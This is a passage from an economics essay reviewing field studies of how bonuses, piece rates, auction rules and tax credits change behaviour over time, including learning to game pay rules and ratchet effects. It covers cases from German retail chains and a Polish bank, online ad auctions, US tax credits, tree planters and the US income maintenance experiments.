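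Sales in the shops with the bonus rose by about 3% relative to the others, and the effect was stable over the three months. In the published version, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2017) report that each dollar spent on the bonus brought in $3.80 in sales and $2.10 in profit. The number of customers rose by about as much as sales did, which suggests that staff served people faster rather than simply persuading each customer to buy more. The gain was larger in busy urban areas, where a long queue is more likely to drive customers away.

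The bonus also worked better in shops where more of the staff could receive it. About 30% of workers were in small part-time jobs for which German tax rules made a bonus impractical. In shops where these workers put in a large share of the hours, the gain fell to zero. Apparently, a few motivated workers could not speed up a shop on their own or persuade colleagues who would get no bonus to work faster.

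After the experiment, the company extended the bonus to every shop. Sales in the original bonus shops and the newly included ones converged between July and December, which Friebel and colleagues take as a sign that the effect was stable in the long term. The convergence partly supports this inference. If the bonus had raised a shop's sales by 3% for three months and then had no effect, the newly included shops would have sold 3% more than the original ones for the first three months, because the original shops' gain would already have ended. If the effect was steady, sales in the two groups should have become equal soon after the new shops got the bonus.

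Convergence is therefore evidence against a rapid fade, but much weaker evidence against a slow one. If the effect wore off over two years, shops that had started the bonus three months apart would still have had similar sales throughout. Once every shop had the bonus, no control group remained for estimating what sales would have been without it.

### Supermarket managers who had little left to learn

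Bonuses brought almost no benefit to another German retailer. *Performance Pay and Prior Learning* (Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang, 2020) reports two randomised experiments in a chain of discount supermarkets. Both rewarded managers for raising customers' average spending per visit, which was about €13.

The first experiment ran from November 2015 to January 2016 and covered 49 district managers, each of whom oversaw about six stores. Half of them could earn €100 a month for each percentage point increase in average spending, adjusted for earlier growth in their district and for the national trend. The bonus had no visible effect after two months, so the company tripled the rate for the third. There was still no visible effect, and the 90% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than about 0.4%.

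District managers said afterwards that they depended on store managers to get anything done. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment a year later with the managers of nearly 300 stores, who could earn €125 per percentage point. They also tried a simpler formula with some of these managers, in case the first one had been too complicated. Neither version worked on average, and the confidence intervals ruled out gains of more than about 1%.

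When the researchers asked what had made it hard to improve, many managers answered that they had already done what they could. One wrote: "I do my best every day and thus a further increase was simply impossible." Others complained that head office decided too much of how they ran their stores. Managers could mainly improve details such as where to place products, how much to order and how to keep the shelves full. They don't need a bonus to keep using what they have learned about such details, such as which products sell well beside the till.

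Manthei and colleagues turned this into a model. A manager's skill in period t, written p_t, consists of what she retains from the previous period and what she gains from her current effort, e_t:

p_t = φp_(t−1) + γe_t.

φ is the share of skill that she retains, and γ is how much skill a unit of effort adds. Profit is f(p_t), which rises with skill but more and more slowly. Even without a bonus she makes some effort, perhaps because she takes pride in the job or because her boss visits twice a week. If that effort is a constant e, her skill grows quickly at first and then levels off at γe/(1 − φ).

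Now suppose she gets a share β of the profit for one period. She raises her effort until

βγf′(p_t) + v′(e_t) = c′(e_t).

The first term is what a little more effort adds to her bonus, v′(e_t) is what it adds to her other rewards, such as approval, and c′(e_t) is the burden it puts on her. As experience makes her more skilled, f′ gets smaller, so the bonus gives her less reason to try harder, and any extra effort she does make adds less to profit.

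In an invented example, a manager's normal effort adds 1 unit of skill per period, she retains 80% of her skill from one period to the next, and her sales equal 100 times the square root of her skill. Her skill is 1 in the first period and eventually levels off at 5. If a bonus led her to add 1.5 units in the first period instead, her sales in that period would be 22% higher. Once her skill had levelled off, the same extra effort would raise sales by only 5%, and the bonus would probably induce less extra effort.

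The results from the second experiment fit this account. The researchers ranked stores by store age, manager age and the manager's time with the company, then averaged the three rankings. Among the least experienced stores, the two bonuses raised average spending by 31 and 37 cents, or more than 2%. The gain was about half as large across all stores in the lower half of the scale, and close to zero among the most experienced. The researchers estimate that in the least experienced third, the bonus brought in at least €378 a month per store in gross profit, assuming a 10% profit margin, and cost about €110.

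These results call for some caution because the researchers formed the hypothesis after seeing the bonuses fail. The group with the clearest gains contained only 45 stores, divided between two bonuses and a control group. Experience was not randomly assigned either, so the pattern could reflect some other difference between the stores. Still, it held for both bonus formulas and after adjustments for store size, previous sales and the manager's rated performance. Bonuses also had less effect on managers whom the company already rated highly, as the model would predict.

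Under the model, part of Safelite's large response to piece rates may have come from giving beginners a reason to learn faster. More than 4.5% of its workforce left each month, and the average installer had been there for only about eight months. Manthei and colleagues cite a later estimate by Lazear and Shaw that installers produced 42% less in their first month than the same people did a year later. How much of the response came from faster learning is uncertain, because Lazear had earlier estimated that a year's experience adds about 10% to output, which implies a much flatter learning curve.

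A lack of response in a short test also doesn't prove that a permanent bonus would fail. In the invented example, suppose a permanent bonus raises the skill that an experienced manager's effort adds each period from 1 unit to 1.1. Her sales rise by only 1% in the first period, but the gain approaches 5% as the extra skill accumulates. The supermarket managers knew that their bonus would last only three months, so they had little reason to start improvements that would take longer to produce results.

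### More pay and pay for more output

In every case where the gain faded, the extra money did not depend on extra output. The students got their raise whatever they did, and the tea pluckers got a higher daily wage while their reward for picking more shrank. Once the pleasure of the raise had passed, it gave them no financial reason to keep up the extra effort. By contrast, an installer at Safelite who slowed down lost money on every window he didn't fit, and a bakery team that let its sales slip could lose that month's bonus.

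Linking pay to output was not enough in the supermarkets, where most managers had already made the improvements available to them. Similarly, in the bakeries, Friebel and colleagues found larger gains in shops with poor sales records, which presumably had more room to improve. So the gains seem most likely to last when workers can still produce more and keep earning more for doing so.

Only a few cases support this pattern, and they differ in many other ways. The students worked for six hours, while Lazear followed installers for over a year. None of these studies gave some workers a flat raise and others an equally generous incentive, then tracked both groups for months. The loss-framed bonus doesn't fit a simple division between feelings that fade and financial motives that last, although workers arguably feel the threat of losing money afresh each time a bonus is at stake.

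Many test contracts both raise pay and strengthen incentives, so early results combine workers' reactions to the two changes. This is a problem for Georgiadis and Powell's method, which divides the change in effort by the change in the marginal incentive. A firm that applied it to the tea plantation in September 2008 would conclude that weaker incentives make people work harder. The error would be harder to notice in an ordinary test of a more generous piece rate. Goodwill from the raise would make workers look more responsive to incentives than they are, so the firm would expect too much from a cheaper contract with the same incentive but no raise.

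## How do people learn to profit from a payment rule, and how long does it take?

Unlike the tea pluckers' goodwill, which faded, knowledge of how to earn more under a contract grows over time. Researchers have observed this learning among bank staff, bidders in advertising auctions and American taxpayers.

People can learn to profit from a rule without cheating. A bidder who learns he can win auctions with lower bids is doing what everyone expects of bidders, even though the seller earns less. However, a loan officer who splits one loan into two to collect a second bonus is manipulating the measure on which the bank pays him. A principal can ban loan-splitting, but all she can do about sensible bidding is plan for it.

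### Thirteen months at a Polish bank

In *Incentive Life-cycles*, Obloj and Sengul (2012) tracked each outlet of a Polish bank for 13 months after the bank changed its incentives, measuring the outlet's revenue from its main type of loan and the total monthly bonuses of its staff. Both grew throughout, but more and more slowly. The share of the revenue that the bank kept rose at first, levelled off and then fell continuously.

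The bank's share of revenue is 1 − B/R, where B is bonuses and R is revenue. It rises when revenue grows by a larger percentage than bonuses and falls when the reverse is true. So in the early months the staff mainly got better at bringing in revenue, and later they mainly got better at turning revenue into bonuses. Obloj and Sengul attribute this to productive and adverse learning happening at different speeds, and they found quantitative and qualitative evidence of both kinds of learning.

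The share alone can't separate the two kinds of learning. If a bonus rate rises with sales, better selling can push bonuses up faster than revenue even when every loan is sound. Identifying adverse learning requires looking at what the staff did to earn the bonuses.

The best month to judge the contract also depends on the measure used. In these invented figures, the share follows the same path as at the bank.

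| Month | Revenue | Bonuses | Amount the bank keeps | Bank's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20.0 | 80.0 | 80% |
| 6 | 130 | 23.4 | 106.6 | 82% |
| 13 | 145 | 29.0 | 116.0 | 80% |

The contract looks best in month 6 when measured by the bank's share of revenue, and in month 13 when measured by the amount the bank keeps. By month 13, however, it is getting worse at the margin, since staff took 37% of the additional revenue in bonuses between months 6 and 13, compared with 11% between months 1 and 6. At the real bank, a test based on the share would have made the contract look best during the plateau, just before the decline began.

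### Paid by the loan, ranked by the zloty

In *Ability, Adverse Learning and Agency Costs*, Frank and Obloj (2009) looked at how managers earned their bonuses. Their data also cover 13 months at a Polish bank after a change of incentives, almost certainly the same bank, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

The bank had several hundred outlets, each with three or four salespeople including the manager. It was expanding and wanted new customers, so it rewarded staff for making small loans to first-time borrowers. These customers could typically borrow up to a month's income, about 2,000 zloty (roughly $670). Bonuses and other variable pay made up over 40% of the average manager's earnings.

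Each month, head office gave every outlet a target for the total value of these loans. Once the outlet passed 80% of its target, the manager earned a bonus for each new loan. The bonus per loan rose in steps until the outlet reached 130% of the target and stayed constant after that.

The value of the manager's loans therefore determined her bonus rate, while the number of loans determined how many bonuses she received. Below 80% of the target, she needed more loan value, so a large loan was best. Above 130%, she could not raise her rate any further, so a small loan earned her as much as a large one.

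Suppose a manager has passed 130% and earns 20 zloty a loan (an invented figure). If a couple wants to borrow 2,000 zloty, she can double her bonus to 40 zloty by lending 1,000 to each of them instead of making a single loan. The bank then lends the same total at the same interest, but does the paperwork twice and pays twice the bonus.

Managers called this "slicing". They could also offer a customer less than he could afford to borrow. In records of more than 500,000 loans, Frank and Obloj found that the share of small loans in an outlet's daily sales rose steadily as the outlet moved through its target.

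### Discounts at the end of the month

Managers could also cut interest rates. They charged less when their outlet was behind the pace needed to reach the target, and more when it was ahead. One told the researchers, "If I'm behind, I do all I can to catch up."

Such discounts are not necessarily manipulation, since the bank let managers set rates on some loans and matching a rival's offer may win a customer worth having. But the timing suggests that many of the discounts served the managers better than the bank. Demand for these loans tends to rise at the end of the month, partly because people need money until payday. A lender seeking profit would normally keep its rates up when demand is high, and the bank's executives discouraged discounts in the last week of the month. Yet in four of the five loan-size groups, managers charged significantly lower rates that week than in the first three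 weeks.

Managers did not simply offer the largest discount every day. They risked sanctions if their terms were too generous, and they had reason to worry about next month's target. The bank kept its method for setting targets secret, but past sales were part of it. Frank and Obloj describe the resulting ratchet effect with a simple model, in which a manager who sells y against a target q earns b(y − q). The next target rises by a fraction λ of whatever she sells above the current one:

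q_(t+1) = q_t + λ(y_t − q_t).

A manager who doesn't know this keeps selling until the cost to her of one more unit, C′(y), equals b. A manager who does know it stops earlier, where

C′(y) = b / (1 + λ/r),

and r is the rate at which she discounts future months. If the target rises by a tenth of any excess and she discounts the future by 10% a month, λ/r is 1, so understanding the system halves her incentive to sell. Holding back in this way is a reasonable response to the plan, and no rule forbids it, but the bank loses sales.

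### Managers who understood the plan

Frank and Obloj expected managers who understood the hidden parts of the plan to make more use of them. They measured this understanding by asking managers to predict their next monthly targets for four products, and classed those with below-average errors as having high "plan knowledge". Interviews with 17 managers broadly supported the measure. The researchers could classify 11 of them as sophisticated or unsophisticated from the interviews alone, and the prediction test classified ten of those 11 the same way.

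Managers with high plan knowledge sold about 11% more loans a day than the others (1.72 against 1.54), but the total value of their loans was only about 2% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Above 130% of the target, small loans made up 6.3 percentage points more of their sales. They also charged lower interest rates on average and raised them more sharply as they caught up with their targets. Having a master's degree made no detectable difference to how managers set rates or loan sizes.

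The skilled managers' higher sales and higher costs both seem to have come from knowing their customers and the bank's procedures well. That knowledge lets a manager sell more loans and also see which loan terms will earn her the most money. In the published version of the study, *Firm‐specific human capital, organizational incentives, and agency costs*, Frank and Obloj (2014) conclude that such managers are more productive at selling loans but leave the bank with profits two percentage points lower.

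Their customers were also slightly worse at repaying. These managers' share of performing loans was 0.7 percentage points lower than that of the other managers, and it tended to fall after a good month and recover after a bad one. Frank and Obloj take this as a sign that these managers relaxed their standards whenever they could do so without attracting attention. They suggest that managers could keep an application away from the central credit department by shaping the information they entered. That would be manipulation in the strict sense, but the repayment figures are only indirect evidence for it.

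The researchers measured plan knowledge after the 13 months were over, when a different incentive plan was in force. Some managers may have scored well because they had spent the previous year working out how to profit from their targets. If so, the measure partly reflects the result of adverse learning and is a weaker indicator of which managers were prone to it at the outset.

### How fast the losses grew

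To estimate what all this cost, Frank and Obloj needed to know how many loans the bank would have sold at other interest rates. On the same day, managers in the same region were at different distances from their targets, and partly for that reason they charged different rates. Frank and Obloj used the rate differences that came from the targets to see how demand responded when rates changed for reasons unrelated to the customers.

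They then compared actual profits with two benchmarks. Managers' choices cost the bank 12% of its profit on these loans compared with charging the interest rate that would have maximised short-term profit. This probably overstates the damage, because a growing bank may want to charge less to win customers who will buy other products later. The second benchmark assumes that managers had kept their rates in the last week of each month at the level of the first three weeks, and the loss against it was 3% of the last week's profit. This probably understates the damage, because managers adjusted rates to suit their bonuses throughout the month.

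On the lower measure, the loss grew between the first month and the thirteenth by 3.6 percentage points among managers with low plan knowledge and by 4.8 points among those with high plan knowledge. It grew fastest at the beginning but was still growing at the end. A two-month test would have missed most of the increase. Since the loss averaged only about 3% over the whole period, it must have been small in the first month.

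In 2009, Frank and Obloj could not establish statistically that losses grew faster among managers with high plan knowledge. In the 2014 version, they state that losses did grow faster in this group. Either way, losses also grew among the less knowledgeable managers, so exploiting the plan was not limited to those who knew it well.

Frank and Obloj interpret the growing losses as adverse learning outpacing productive learning. Their demand estimates account for month-to-month changes in the market, which removes one rival explanation. But every outlet was on the same plan, so they had no comparison group still working under the old one. Something else that changed over the year, such as tougher competition at month's end, could have produced part of the trend.

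Without a comparison group, the study also can't show whether the bank should have adopted the plan. It shows that the plan's costs grew as managers gained experience, but its benchmarks are what the bank would have earned if managers had set terms in its interest, and no known contract would have made them do that. Even in the thirteenth month, the bank may well have earned more under the new plan than it would have under the old one.

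### What should a bidder do when the price rule changes?

Bank managers had only one target a month to learn from. Online advertisers take part in enormous numbers of auctions, so one might expect them to adapt to a new rule almost immediately. When someone opens a web page, a platform can auction the right to show them an advertisement. The publisher that owns the page is the seller, and automated systems bid on behalf of the advertisers.

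Around 2019, many of these markets moved from second-price to first-price auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An advertiser should bid exactly what showing the ad is worth to it, because a lower bid wouldn't reduce the price it pays when it wins and could only make it lose auctions it would have profited from winning. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. An advertiser that bids the full value gains nothing by winning, so it should bid less, which is known as bid shading.

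How much less depends on the competition. If x is the value of the ad to the bidder and G(b) is the probability that a bid of b wins, the expected gain is

G(b)(x − b).

A lower bid makes each win more profitable but less likely. The best bid balances the two.

Suppose two advertisers compete for ad spaces, and the value of each space to either of them is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $6. In a second-price auction, they bid their full values and the winner pays the lower bid, which averages $2. In a first-price auction, each does best to bid half its value if the other does the same. The higher value averages $4, so the price again averages $2. Economists call this revenue equivalence, and it holds exactly only under special conditions, such as the bidders being alike.

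If both advertisers went on bidding their full values after the switch, the average price would be $4. If they shaded their bids by a quarter instead of a half, it would be $3. A publisher that measured its revenue while the average price was $3 would conclude that first-price auctions had raised it by 50%, but that gain would fall to zero once the advertisers shaded by a half. There would be nothing improper in this, since they would only be bidding sensibly under the rule the publisher had chosen.

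### Prices that jumped and then slipped

Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021), in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, studied publishers that switched auction formats at different times, so they could compare the change in price at publishers that had switched with the change over the same period at publishers that had not. In the May 2026 revision, they added a method for cases where prices in the two groups were already moving differently before the switch.

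The price of showing an ad once jumped by between 25% and 75% at the publishers that switched. Among the later switches, the increase then tended to shrink, although how far depends on the statistical specification. Goke and colleagues regard this as suggestive evidence that bidders shaded too little at first and gradually learned to shade more. According to Alcobendas and Zeithammer, an earlier version of the paper was more definite and found that average prices returned to their old level within 60 days.

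Even the quicker of these adjustments takes longer than many A/B tests. A 50% jump in revenue that shrank steadily to nothing over 60 days would earn a publisher the equivalent of about 15 extra days of ordinary revenue, but it would give no reason to prefer first-price auctions for the following year.

The comparison between publishers is a strength, but the same advertisers can bid at several publishers. An advertiser that finds first-price auctions expensive may move some of its spending to publishers that have not switched. That would raise prices in the comparison group and make the effect of the switch look smaller than it was.

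### The market adjusted, but did the bidders?

Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, examined a platform that changed the payment rule in all of its American auctions at once in early 2019, after announcing the date widely. They first looked at one large American website, and used websites in foreign markets that still had the old rule to estimate what it would have earned without the change.

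Revenue and prices rose after the switch, then returned to about their expected levels after five weeks. The increase in revenue was statistically significant only in the second and third weeks. The obvious interpretation is that bidders overpaid for a month and then learned to shade their bids.

To check this, Alcobendas and Zeithammer followed individual ads for four months, starting a month before the switch. Their sample contains 19 million bids for 11 long-running ads from four large bidders, and they compared bids for the same ad in the same place on the same website. Bids were about 5% lower on average after the switch, but the average price paid per impression was 34% higher in both the first month and the third.

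The higher price does not prove that bidders shaded too little. Competition might have become tougher, in which case paying more could be sensible. So the researchers worked out the lowest value that could justify each bid. A bidder who chooses b over a bid lower by s must expect to gain at least as much from b. With G(b) as the probability of winning, this implies

x > b + s × G(b − s) / [G(b) − G(b − s)].

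Suppose a bid of 50 cents per thousand impressions wins 6% of the time, and a bid of 40 cents would win 5% of the time. The formula implies that bidding 50 cents makes sense only if a thousand impressions are worth more than $1. If they are worth 60 cents, the lower bid is better, because a 5% chance of gaining 20 cents is worth more than a 6% chance of gaining 10 cents.

Alcobendas and Zeithammer inferred each ad's true value from its bids before the switch, when bidding the full value was the best strategy. They found that bids on an average ad after the switch made sense only if the switch had raised the value of an impression by at least 30%. Three months after the switch, bidders were still shading their bids too little on about three-quarters of the ads, and this share showed no sign of falling. The researchers conclude that these bidders needed more than three months to adjust, if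 they ever did.

Sophistication does not seem to explain who adjusted. Each of the three bidders with more than one ad in the sample shaded its bids too little throughout on at least one ad. One bidder cut its bids on one ad by about 30% and kept them there. On another ad, it cut them by 43% in the first month but had almost restored them by the third.

One reason may be that the right bid is hard to learn from experience. A bidder's records show how often its actual bids won, but not how often lower bids would have won the same auctions. Its win rate in auctions where it did bid less is misleadingly high, because it tended to bid less when competition was weak. To learn how far it can safely shade its bids, it has to experiment with different bids for similar opportunities. In the terms of Camerer and Ho's learning model, bidders get little information about missed payoffs, so they learn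 slowly despite millions of rounds of practice. Alcobendas and Zeithammer also can't rule out that the bidders were paying little attention to their old ads.

It is unclear why the website's prices came back down while these bidders kept overpaying. The long-running ads were not a representative sample, so these bidders may have bid more carefully on new ads, or other bidders may have shaded their bids more or left the market. Either way, an average that has returned to its old level is weak evidence that each participant has learned, and it could move again if some of the remaining bidders improve later.

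Alcobendas and Zeithammer warn that slow adjustment makes short A/B tests of large changes to an auction hard to interpret. A test on a small share of auctions might be even less informative than the platform-wide switch. Bidders would gain less from working out a new strategy for a few auctions than for the whole market, so they might keep overbidding for the entire test.

### Learning from the neighbours

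Knowledge of the American earned income tax credit has taken years to spread. The credit supplements the income of people with low earnings. It rises with earnings at first, then stays level, and then falls, so a family receives the largest amount only if its earnings are within a certain range. Congress created the credit in 1975 and greatly enlarged it in the 1990s.

Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2013), in *Using Differences in Knowledge across Neighborhoods to Uncover the Impacts of the EITC on Earnings*, studied tax records from 1996 to 2009. Some self-employed people, who report their own income, report almost exactly the amount that brings the largest refund. The researchers used the share of people doing this in a neighbourhood as a measure of how well its residents understood the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). The share varied widely between neighbourhoods, and over the years the practice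 spread to areas where it had been rare.

The most persuasive evidence that people learned from those around them comes from families who moved. After moving to an area where many people reported incomes near the most rewarding amount, they began to report incomes closer to that amount themselves. Those who moved from such an area to one where the practice was less common continued it. This pattern is what we would expect if people learn locally and remember what they learned, and it is hard to explain by differences in the kind of work available in each area.

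In much of this reporting, the self-employed changed the income on the form without changing how much they earned. Employees can't do this easily because their employers report wages to the tax authorities. Chetty and his colleagues found that employees in well-informed areas also responded more to the credit after the birth of a child, which makes a family eligible for more money. These employees responded mainly by earning more. The same local knowledge therefore led some people to misreport their income and others to work more, as the credit was meant to encourage.

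### Weeks, months or years

The number of chances to practise explains little of the difference in speed. The bank's managers had only 13 monthly targets, while the advertisers' systems bid millions of times and mostly failed to adjust. Being able to tell what another choice would have earned seems to matter more. A bank manager who knew the bonus formula could work out in her head that two small loans paid better than one large one. An advertiser had to estimate how rivals would bid. Taxpayers could look up the credit's schedule, but many had to hear about it from someone else first.

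The times in the table are mostly minimums, because several of the studies ended while behaviour was still changing. The times also describe groups, and some individuals will have learned much sooner. The Kenyan teachers are included because theirs is the only randomised programme among these cases.

| Setting | What people learned | Time taken | Quality of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish bank, all outlet staff (Obloj and Sengul) | To bring in more loan revenue, then to draw more in bonuses from it | The bank's share rose, levelled off and fell within 13 months | Weak: one bank followed over time |
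| Polish bank, outlet managers (Frank and Obloj) | To set loan sizes and interest rates to suit their bonuses | Losses were still growing after 13 months | Weak: every outlet was on the same plan, and the benchmarks are estimates |
| Publishers that switched auction rules at different times (Goke and colleagues) | To bid less in first-price auctions | Within 60 days in an earlier version; gradual and less certain in the latest | Fairly good: other publishers had not yet switched |
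| One large website after a platform-wide switch (Alcobendas and Zeithammer) | Unclear, though average prices returned to normal | About five weeks | Moderate: the comparison websites were in other countries |
| Eleven long-running ads on that website (Alcobendas and Zeithammer) | To shade bids, but not by enough on most ads | More than three months for about three-quarters of the ads | Close comparison of the same ads, but a small and unusual sample |
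| American tax credit (Chetty, Friedman and Saez) | Which income brings the largest refund | Years | Good: very large sample, with evidence from people who moved |
| Kenyan schools (Glewwe and colleagues) | Which activities raised scores on the prize formula | Mainly in the second year | Randomised, but weaker for comparing the two years |

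## What changes when agents know that they are being tested?

The bank managers, advertisers and taxpayers needed time to learn how to profit from a payment rule, but workers who know or suspect that they are being tested may behave differently from the first day. They may hold back effort because they expect good results to lead to worse terms. They may rearrange their work because they know the new terms will soon end, or slow down because colleagues have a better deal.

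### A small sacrifice for a better rate

Holding back to protect future terms, the ratchet effect described earlier, can cost a worker very little. Suppose that selling y knife sets a week takes a seller effort worth y²/4 dollars. Her best choice is to sell 20 sets a week at a piece rate of $10, and 22 at $11. The company tries the $11 rate on her for six weeks, then sets the rate for the next six. She expects it to leave the rate at $11 if she stays at 20 sets, but to cut it to $10 if her sales rise, because it will decide the job is easier than it thought.

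| What she does during the test | Weekly gain during the test, after effort | Rate afterwards | Weekly gain afterwards, after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells 22 sets | $121 | $10 | $100 |
| Sells 20 sets | $120 | $11 | $121 |

Holding back costs her $1 a week and later earns her an extra $21 a week. The loss is small because her last two sets are barely worth the effort of selling. The company sees her sell 20 sets a week at both rates and concludes that a higher rate doesn't increase sales, although she would have sold 22 if it had guaranteed her the $11 rate from the start.

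She would hold back much further if she had to. Selling d sets fewer than 22 costs her d²/4 dollars a week, so she would give up as many as nine sets a week to keep the $11 rate for six more weeks, but no more than five if only two weeks remained after the test.

Often the later rate falls gradually as sales rise. If each extra set she sells per week during the test lowers the later rate by k, she stops where

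c′(y₁) = w₁ − kTy₂.

Here c′(y₁) is the effort cost of one more set, w₁ is the rate during the test, y₂ is her later weekly sales and T is the length of the later period divided by the length of the test. The formula ignores discounting. If k is 5 cents, y₂ is 20 and T is 2, she behaves as if the test rate were $2 lower.

The ratchet effect makes a test understate how much workers would produce under a contract they could rely on. The test overstates output if workers like the new contract and think the firm will keep it only if results are good, because this gives them a reason to work unusually hard until the firm decides. If the firm really will cut the rate every time sales rise, the reduced output in the test is a fair forecast of what the firm will get.

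### Tree planters on a trial rate

Steep or rocky ground slows tree planters, so firms pay more per tree there. The manager usually samples each block of land, sets a piece rate and keeps it until the planters finish the block. In *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, Bellemare and Shearer (2014) arranged for one firm's manager not to commit to keeping the rate fixed on two blocks in June 2010.

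He told the planters that he had not had time to inspect the land, but that it seemed similar to a block they had recently planted at 16 cents a tree, so they would start at the same rate. After two or three days he would check their average output. If it was lower than on the earlier block, he would raise the rate, even for trees already planted, but he did not say by how much. In fact he had picked the two blocks because their conditions matched, so any raise would be a pure gain for the planters. They knew that the rate was provisional but not that they were in an experiment.

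| | Short block | Long block |
|---|---|---|
| Planters | 15 | 8 |
| Days of work announced | 5 | 10 |
| Trees per planter per day at a fixed 16 cents (earlier block) | 1,667 | 1,821 |
| During the trial at 16 cents | 1,566 | 1,246 |
| After the raise to 20 cents | 1,910 | 1,650 |
| Fall during the trial, adjusted for weather and planter | 266 | 572 |

Bellemare and Shearer put the loss of output at 20% to 40%, but the upper figure looks too high. They get it by dividing the fall of 572 trees by a constant from their regression, and that constant is well below the planters' actual average at the fixed rate. As a share of that average, the adjusted fall was about 31% on the long block and 16% on the short one. The unadjusted fall on the short block was only 6% and could have been due to chance.

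Holding back was profitable for planters on the long block. They earned about $291 a day at the fixed rate. Counting the retroactive raise, they made about $249 a day during the three-day trial and $330 a day after it. On these averages, a planter lost about $127 during the trial and could make about $270 more than at the fixed rate over the remaining seven days, while planting fewer trees throughout.

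The planters held back more on the long block, where they had more time to enjoy a raise, as the theory predicts. This suggests that a firm can weaken the ratchet effect by moving workers between jobs. But the crew on the long block was also about half the size, which would have made it easier to agree on a slower pace. With only one block of each length, the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The experiment was also short, and the planters worked on the comparison blocks earlier, in different weather. Its main strength is that it compares the same people with and without a commitment from the firm.

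Ordinary company records are harder to interpret, because targets and results influence each other. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) uses a model of target setting to show that the statistical tests in earlier research can indicate a ratchet effect where there is none.

### How quickly do people learn to hold back?

In *Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) found that laboratory subjects learned only slowly that holding back could benefit them. The tree planters worked it out within a day or two, probably because their manager had told them exactly what would trigger a raise. Planters who had been with the firm longer held back no more than newer ones.

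Setting later terms from a group's output should weaken each worker's motive to hold back during the test. If one planter in a crew of eight plants 80 fewer trees, the crew's average falls by only ten. She alone loses the pay for those trees, but all eight benefit from any raise, so a selfish planter would let the others hold back instead.

The planters held back even though their raise depended on the crew's average. On the short block, nearly all of the fall in output came on the second day, after they had had an evening to talk. Bellemare and Shearer take this as a sign of coordination, although the day-by-day pattern disappears when they combine the two blocks. Group-based terms therefore can't be relied on to stop workers from holding back in a small crew whose members know each other, though they would probably work better among several hundred sellers who have never met.

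A longer test reduces the ratchet effect if it leaves workers less time to benefit from better terms afterwards. A longer test doesn't help if the firm keeps revising the terms, as the Polish bank did with its monthly targets, because each revision gives workers a new reason to hold back.

Even a firm commitment may not restore normal output at once. Adjusted for weather, planters on the long block still planted about 234 fewer trees a day after the raise than at the fixed 16 cents. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that they may have been afraid to reveal that they had been holding back. Alternatively, the higher rate may have let them reach the income they wanted with less work. A firm that compared only these two periods would conclude that paying 25% more per tree reduces the number planted.

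### Terms that will soon end

Workers may respond differently to a contract they know is temporary, even if they don't expect their results to affect later terms. Economists studied this problem closely because of the American negative income tax experiments, which ran from 1968 to 1982. A negative income tax guarantees a family a minimum income and reduces the payment as the family earns more. With a guarantee of $5,000 and a tax rate of 50%, a family that earns $4,000 receives a payment of $3,000.

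Such a plan gives people two reasons to work less. It makes them better off, so they can afford more free time, which economists call the income effect. There is also a substitution effect: each hour of work adds less to what they have to spend, so they give up less by taking time off.

Most of the experiments lasted only three years. In *Making Inferences from Controlled Income Maintenance Experiments*, Metcalf (1971) asked what they could show about a permanent programme if families plan over their whole lives. He found that a temporary programme distorts the two effects in opposite directions.

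It understates the income effect because three years of payments add little to a lifetime's income. Metcalf's model gives the relation

permanent income effect = (1 + R) × temporary income effect,

where

R = [1 − (1 + r)^(1 − N)] / r.

N is the family's planning horizon, counted in periods the length of the experiment, and r is the interest rate per period. For a three-year experiment, a 30-year horizon and an annual interest rate of 10%, N is 10, r is 0.331 and R is about 2.8. The permanent income effect would then be nearly four times as large as the one the experiment measured.

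A temporary experiment, by contrast, overstates the substitution effect. Suppose a man who earns $400 a week plans to take a month off at some point to repair his house. Under a temporary plan with a 50% tax rate, each week off costs him $200 instead of $400, so he takes the month off before the plan ends. If the plan were permanent, he would have no reason to hurry. Burtless, in *The Work Response*, calls this a "sale on leisure".

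The net error depends on the plan. A temporary experiment probably understates how much a plan would reduce work if the guarantee is generous and the tax rate is low, because the income effect then matters more. It may overstate the reduction if the guarantee is small and the tax rate is high.

A short test of a temporary rise in a piece rate overstates how much more a seller would work in the long run if the rise were permanent, for two reasons. She has an incentive to work extra evenings while the rate is high and take evenings off later, which she would not have under a permanent rate. A permanent raise would also make her richer over her lifetime, so she might eventually choose to work fewer evenings.

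Metcalf assumes that people can borrow freely, adjust immediately and without cost, and know exactly when the programme will end. If a worker has to invest time or money before she can produce more, the error can go in the opposite direction. This may have happened in the three-month bonus test on German supermarket managers.

### Three years or five in Seattle and Denver

Metcalf suggested measuring the bias by giving some families a longer programme. The experiment in Seattle and Denver did this, putting 71% of its 4,800 families on three-year plans, 25% on five-year plans and 4% on 20-year plans. The table uses figures from Burtless's survey to show how much less families on the three- and five-year plans worked than control families.

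| | Fall in hours, three-year plans | Largest fall in hours, five-year plans | When the largest fall came | Time to reach 90% of the full response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands | 7% | 13% | Years 3 and 4 | 2.4 years |
| Wives | 14% | 27% | Years 4 and 5 | 3.6 years |
| Single mothers | 13% | 32% | Year 5 | 4.5 years |

Part of the difference comes from slow adjustment. By these estimates, a three-year plan ended before wives and single mothers had fully responded to it. But even at the same point, such as two years in, husbands and wives on five-year plans had cut their hours by more than those on three-year plans. Both groups had had the same time to adjust, so slow adjustment can't explain this gap, which suggests that couples were responding to how long they expected the payments to last. There was no such gap among single mothers.

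The tax rate also seems to have had the effect that Metcalf predicted. According to Burtless, *Inferences concerning labor supply behavior based on limited-duration experiments* (Burtless and Greenberg, 1982) found that participants on three-year plans reacted significantly more strongly to the tax than those on five-year plans. Burtless and Greenberg estimated that people in the experiment, particularly women, responded more to the tax than they would have in a permanent programme.

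Later research has weakened the case that five-year plans reduced work more than three-year plans overall. About 60% of the households were also in a job-training experiment, and the original researchers made strong assumptions about its effects. Stephens (2007) relaxed those assumptions in *Are There Treatment Duration Differences in the Seattle and Denver Income Maintenance Experiments?* and found that the gap between the plans fell by more than half for men and was no longer statistically significant. For women, it almost disappeared.

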